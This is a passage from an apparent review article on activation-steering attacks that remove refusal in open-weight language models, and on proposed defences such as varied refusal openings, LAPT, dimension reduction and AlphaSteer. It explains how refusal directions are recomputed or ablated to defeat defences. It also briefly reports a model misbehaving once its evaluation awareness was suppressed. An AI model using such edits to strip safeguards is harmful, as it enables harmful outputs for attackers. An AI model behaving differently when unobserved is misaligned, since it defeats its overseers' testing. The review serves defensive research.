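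Average quality across all answers doesn't show whether the harmful ones are readable. Suppose one method produces 50 fluent refusals with a quality of 5 and 50 garbled harmful answers with a quality of 1. Another produces 50 refusals and 50 harmful answers, all with a quality of 3. Both have an ASR of 50 per cent and an average quality of 3, but only the second gives an attacker anything readable. Counting only answers that are both harmful and coherent would distinguish the two methods.

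## Who can use this weakness, and can training remove it?

Steering requires changing a model's hidden states while it runs, so a user who can only type prompts cannot use it. Training has made refusal harder to suppress in several small models, but mostly in tests against a single kind of edit. There is much less evidence on whether such training works against attackers who examine the defended model and adjust the edit to it.

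### Access to the activations

Anyone who can run a model from its weights can change any hidden state it computes. This includes people who download an open-weight model, whose weights are public, as well as people who steal a closed model's weights and employees who work with them. If a company offered steering as a feature of a hosted model, its customers could also suppress refusal unless the company restricted which vectors and strengths they could use.

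Developers can steer their own closed models for testing. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) mentions an Anthropic test in which steering suppressed a Claude model's awareness that it was being evaluated. In one trial, the steered model misbehaved 8 per cent of the time, although it had given almost no unsafe answers in standard tests.

Someone who has a model's weights can also remove refusal by fine-tuning the model on harmful answers. Steering is attractive because finding a refusal direction takes only a few hundred instructions and no training. A defence against steering can therefore make misuse harder, but it can't make published weights safe by itself.

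### Can a prompt produce the same hidden state?

Mishra and colleagues argue that no prompt can produce the same hidden states as a steering vector. If one could, every successful steering attack would point to a possible prompt attack. A model accepts a finite number of prompts, while hidden states form a continuous space, so the mapping from prompts to hidden states can't be surjective. This means that some points in the space come from no prompt. It remains open whether steered states coincide with any of the points that prompts reach.

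The proof considers the squared distance between the steered state for one prompt s and the unsteered state for another prompt s′, as a function of the model's weights Θ:

g(Θ) = ‖h_steered(s) − h(s′)‖².

If a transformer uses suitably smooth functions, g is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. So if the two states differ for at least one choice of weights, the probability that they match exactly under randomly drawn weights is zero. Nikolaou and colleagues had already used this argument to show that different prompts almost surely produce different states, and that ordinary training preserves this property.

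Mishra and colleagues extend the result to random steering vectors and to difference-in-means vectors. Someone could still construct a vector that moves one prompt's state exactly onto another's, but the two prompts' states would almost surely differ at the next token.

This result is much weaker than it sounds, because it covers only exact matches between a prompt's hidden states and the steered ones. The same proof applies to a steering vector one billionth as long as the hidden state, which would be unlikely to change any word of the answer. A prompt whose states came very close to the steered ones would probably produce the same behaviour, and Mishra and colleagues leave these near-matches to future work. The proof also doesn't cover quantisation (storing a model's numbers at low precision), though their experiments gave similar results with a quantised model.

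A jailbreak also doesn't have to reproduce the whole state. In the toy example, ablating r changed h = (5, 2, 1, 3) to (0.84, −1.12, 1, 3). A prompt that produced (0.84, −1.12, 2, 1) would reach a different state that also has zero component along r. If refusal depended only on that component, the prompt would suppress refusal just as well as the ablation.

The experiments are more informative about near-matches, but they cover only three chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and ten harmful requests. The first experiment used SipIt, an inversion algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one that reproduces the given hidden state, and moves on to the next position. SipIt recovered the prompts from unsteered states but failed at the first token for every steered one. When the researchers took the nearest token at each position instead, they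 mostly got the original request back, and the model refused it as usual.

The failure at the first token is unsurprising, because the hidden state there depends on only one token and so has no more possible values than there are tokens in the vocabulary. SipIt also assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original, so its failure does not rule out a longer prompt that comes close to the steered state at the end of the request.

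The second experiment tested longer prompts by placing up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the real one. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama 3.2 1B complied more often, but its hidden states moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. Mishra and colleagues conclude that prompting with examples and steering work by different mechanisms. But a long prefix changes the hidden state in many ways unrelated to refusal, and the total distance includes all of them. Measuring only the component along the refusal direction would better test whether the examples and the steering vector suppress the same signal.

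Whether a model resists one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence of whether it resists the other. For example, Mishra and colleagues compared steering with an attack that forces the answer to begin with the word "Here". The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent on 572 harmful requests.

| Model | No attack | Forced opening | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.1 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
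| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7 | 77.4 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8 | 92.8 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3 8B with LAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.0 |

In latent adversarial training (LAT), a model learns to refuse even when an optimiser perturbs its hidden states. The trained model resisted the forced opening completely but was still very vulnerable to steering. A developer who tested it only with the forced opening would have missed this weakness.

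The rates are probably too high, because refusals were identified using a list of phrases. By this measure, Gemma complied with nearly half of the requests even without an attack. Mishra and colleagues call the forced opening a black-box attack, but it requires control over the start of the answer, which users of an ordinary chat window don't have.

### Varied refusal openings

Labunets (2026) argues in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* that refusal is concentrated in one direction partly because most refusals open with stock phrases. If so, developers could make refusal harder to ablate by training on refusals that begin in different ways.

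The argument starts from the gradient that a training example produces at the last layer. Let r be the first token of the desired refusal, w_r the vector that the model uses to score that token, p the model's current probabilities for all tokens, and W the matrix of all the scoring vectors. The gradient of the loss with respect to the final hidden state is

g = Wp − w_r.

Training moves the hidden state against g, and so towards w_r. If every refusal begins with "I", all the examples move it towards the same vector, while refusals with different openings move it in different directions.

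Labunets measures this concentration by stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is 1 when all rows are multiples of one vector, and it rises as the rows spread more evenly over several directions. For a matrix that records only which token opens each refusal, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common opening. If 60 of 80 refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 80/60, or about 1.33. With 16 equally common openings, it is 16.

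The main test used OLMo 2 1B, a small open chat model. Labunets fine-tuned five copies to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions. The training refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens, depending on the copy. He compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60 per cent of the questions. In copies trained with more first tokens, the hidden states behind the refusals had a higher stable rank, and ablating one difference-in-means direction removed fewer refusals.

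The attacker had an advantage in this test because Labunets computed the direction from the same prompts he tested it on. The defence's benefit therefore can't come from the attacker using an outdated vector. But Labunets did not test removing several directions at once, which is the obvious response to a defence that spreads refusal out. In Qwen3 8B, Winninger's edit suppressed far more refusals with five directions than with one, so varied openings might only force an attacker to remove more directions.

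A higher stable rank also doesn't prove that more directions cause refusal, because stable rank measures how the hidden states vary, and some of that variation may not affect the answer. Comparing checkpoints adds some uncertainty too, because the copies needed different numbers of training steps and the effect of ablation changed quickly during training.

In another test, Labunets left the model unchanged and selected sets of harmful prompts whose reference answers had more or less varied opening words. Sets with more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and ablation was somewhat less effective on them. However, the sets contained different prompts, so a wider range of topics could explain the difference. The model's own refusals were also much less varied than the reference answers, so adding variety to the training data might not add much to the model's behaviour.

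The defence would also have to remain effective through the rest of training. Labunets compared OLMo 2 checkpoints from successive stages and found no effective refusal direction in the base model. One appeared after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Ablation was considerably more effective at the later checkpoints, after preference training and reinforcement learning. The stages differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but varied refusals used only in the supervised stage could lose some of their effect later. Labunets considers the method unlikely to be a complete defence.

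### Training on noisy activations

Gu and colleagues showed that noise in the hidden states can break refusal, and they also trained models to withstand that noise. Their method, layer-wise adversarial patch training (LAPT), starts from 4,862 cases in which noise at a particular layer turned a safe answer into an unsafe one. They used 60 per cent of these for training and kept the rest for testing.

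During training, they added random noise at the vulnerable layer and taught the model to give its original safe answer anyway. This took only 20 steps. They then averaged the new weights with the original ones, choosing the proportions so that accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, stayed within 5 points of its original level.

The table shows the ASR of noise at the most vulnerable layer and the score on the mathematics test GSM8K, both in per cent.

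| Chat model | ASR before | ASR after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 28 | 76 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36 | 13 | 91 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 30 | 82 | 79 |

The method cut the ASR by more than half in the two smaller models but had little effect in Llama 3.1 8B. The rates for Llama 3.1 8B are consistent with a test on 20 or 40 requests, in which case the improvement is one or two requests. The averaging step may explain some of the difference between models, since mixing in more of the original weights would probably bring back some of the original weakness. In the base models of the same three sizes, the ASR also fell, by 13 to 20 points.

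LAPT's name is misleading, because its noise is random rather than chosen to do harm. The main results test the trained models only against the same kind of noise. An attacker would more likely use the refusal vector or an optimised perturbation, and either would be a harder test.

Training with random noise may not prepare a model for a refusal vector, because the noise is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. The model therefore almost never trains with most of its refusal component removed. Latent adversarial training (LAT) uses optimised perturbations, which are closer to a real attack, but steering still suppressed most refusals in the LAT model that Mishra and colleagues tested.

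### Reducing the number of dimensions

In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) suggest that large hidden states make steering easier because they leave more room for concepts to form clear directions. In their plots, hidden states for positive and negative emotions formed separate groups in models with more than 3,000 dimensions but overlapped in smaller ones. They therefore propose two ways to pass a model's activations through a space with fewer dimensions.

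The first uses the fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform (FJLT), a random projection that roughly preserves the distances between points. Attention components are divided into heads, each of which compares two short vectors per token, called the query and the key, to decide how much one token draws on another. The FJLT model shortens these vectors to 64 or 96 dimensions in one head of every layer. The second method, called Bottleneck, inserts a step between two layers that compresses the whole hidden state to half its dimensions and expands it again:

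h′ = σ(h W_down W_up).

Here W_down is a d × k matrix, W_up is a k × d matrix, k is smaller than d, and σ is an activation function. Both methods also need fine-tuning so that the altered model can work normally and still refuse.

Teo and colleagues attacked the models with activation addition and measured the percentage of harmful requests the models still refused. The table gives these percentages, and higher is better. Each "tuned only" column shows a model with the same fine-tuning as the defended model to its right, but without the reduction in dimensions.

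| Model | No attack | Attacked | Tuned only | FJLT | Tuned only | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 97 | 3 | 66 | 94 | 55 | 95 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 92 | 41 | 37 | 90 | 0 | 82 |
| Qwen2 7B | 99 | 11 | 14 | 89 | 8 | 23 |

FJLT restored most refusals in all three models. Bottleneck worked well in Llama and fairly well in Gemma, but hardly at all in Qwen. Fine-tuning alone explains part of the improvement in Llama and none of it in the other two models.

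Llama defended with FJLT performed close to the original model on general text and on the instruction dataset Alpaca, but extremely poorly on database queries, dialogue summaries and school mathematics. Teo and colleagues suggest that the projection may compress the model's knowledge too much, so that the model works well only on material similar to its fine-tuning data. Bottleneck kept Llama's performance close to normal on these tasks, so it is the more practical method where it works.

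The proposed explanation is less convincing than the results. Teo and colleagues show that an upper bound on the complexity of linear classifiers grows with √(D/N), where D is the number of dimensions and N the number of examples. They conclude that using fewer dimensions should make a steering vector harder for an attacker to identify. But this complexity measures how well a classifier can fit random labels. The difference between harmful and harmless requests is real, and a projection that preserves distances should keep the two groups apart.

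Neither method permanently reduces the number of dimensions in the hidden states. FJLT changes only how one head computes its attention scores, and layers after the bottleneck can again write to all d dimensions. Having fewer dimensions does not by itself protect a model. Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048, as many as the bottleneck leaves in Llama 2 7B. Steering it still reached an ASR of 98 per cent, though the phrase list may inflate that figure.

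Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning moved the refusal direction. It is unclear from Teo and colleagues' main description of the attack whether they used the original models' vectors against the defended models. If they did, some of those vectors may no longer have matched the refusal direction. Computing a new vector from each defended model would show how much of the protection remains.

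### Steering towards refusal

Operators can also use steering as a defence, by adding the refusal vector while the model runs. A fixed vector makes the model refuse harmless requests too, so the edit needs to depend on the request. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with one computed from the hidden state:

h′ = h + λΔh,

where λ is the steering strength and Δ is a matrix. Δh should be close to zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones.

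To meet the first condition, Sheng, Shen and colleagues collect hidden states from many harmless requests and find the null space, the directions along which these states have almost no component. A projection P keeps only the part of a hidden state h that lies in the null space. They then set Δ = MP and use regularised least squares to find the matrix M that brings MPh as close as possible to the refusal vector on a set of harmful requests.

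Suppose hidden states have three dimensions and the harmless examples are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). The third component is zero in both, so P keeps only that dimension. If a harmful request produces (2, 1, 4) and the refusal vector is (1, 2, 0), then M can map a third component of 4 to that vector, and the edit gives (3, 3, 4) at λ = 1. A new harmless request with the state (3, 2, 0.4) receives only a tenth of the refusal vector. With thousands of real requests, no direction is completely unused, so the method treats the least-used directions as empty, and harmless states change slightly.

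Sheng and colleagues tested the method against seven kinds of jailbreak prompt, each applied to 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o judged the answers. The utility score averages results on general instructions, two mathematics tests and harmless requests that sound dangerous. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Attacks resisted, no defence | Fixed vector | AlphaSteer | Utility, no defence | Fixed vector | AlphaSteer |
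|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 100 | 92 | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21 | 100 | 97 | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25 | 99 | 98 | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

The fixed vector stopped almost every attack but left the models nearly useless for ordinary work. AlphaSteer kept most of the protection while lowering utility by less than 2 points. Its weakest result was on Llama, where it resisted only 63 per cent of requests written in cipher. An attacker could also look for prompts whose hidden states resemble those of harmless requests, because AlphaSteer is designed to leave such states almost unchanged.

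AlphaSteer can defend a hosted service against harmful prompts, but it does not remove the weakness from the model. It works only while the operator keeps it switched on. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out and steer the model as easily as before. Sheng and colleagues also acknowledge that AlphaSteer's regression could produce the opposite vector and help an attacker.

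### Attackers who adapt

An attacker with the weights can examine the defended model before choosing an edit. In the toy example, suppose training moves refusal from r = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) to s = (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). Ablating r no longer affects refusal, because the two directions are at right angles, but an attacker who computes the difference in means again would find s and remove it as easily as before.

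The table shows which steering attacks the main tests of each defence covered.

| Defence | Recomputed refusal vector | Masked vector | Several directions | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied refusal openings | Yes | No | No | No |
| LAPT | No | No | No | Yes |
| FJLT and Bottleneck | Unclear | No | No | No |
| AlphaSteer | No | No | No | No |

Each kind of attack would expose a different weakness. An attacker succeeds by recomputing the vector if training has only moved the refusal direction, or by removing several directions if training has only spread refusal out. A masked vector could leave out dimensions where the defence counteracts steering. Random vectors, which an attacker can use without knowing anything about refusal, reveal that the model is fragile in general.

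An attacker needs only one of these edits to work, so a defence should be judged by its result against the most effective one rather than by its average. Suppose one defence holds the ASR to 5 per cent against three attacks but allows 90 per cent against the fourth, while another allows 40 per cent against all four. The first has the lower average, about 26 per cent, but an adaptive attacker would succeed 90 per cent of the time against it, compared with 40 per cent against the second.

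The defended models are small (OLMo 2 1B to Gemma 2 9B) and fairly old (most date from 2023 or 2024). Sheng and colleagues say it is unknown how well AlphaSteer works on larger models and reasoning models. The other results are also weak evidence about such models, which may respond differently to steering even without a defence.
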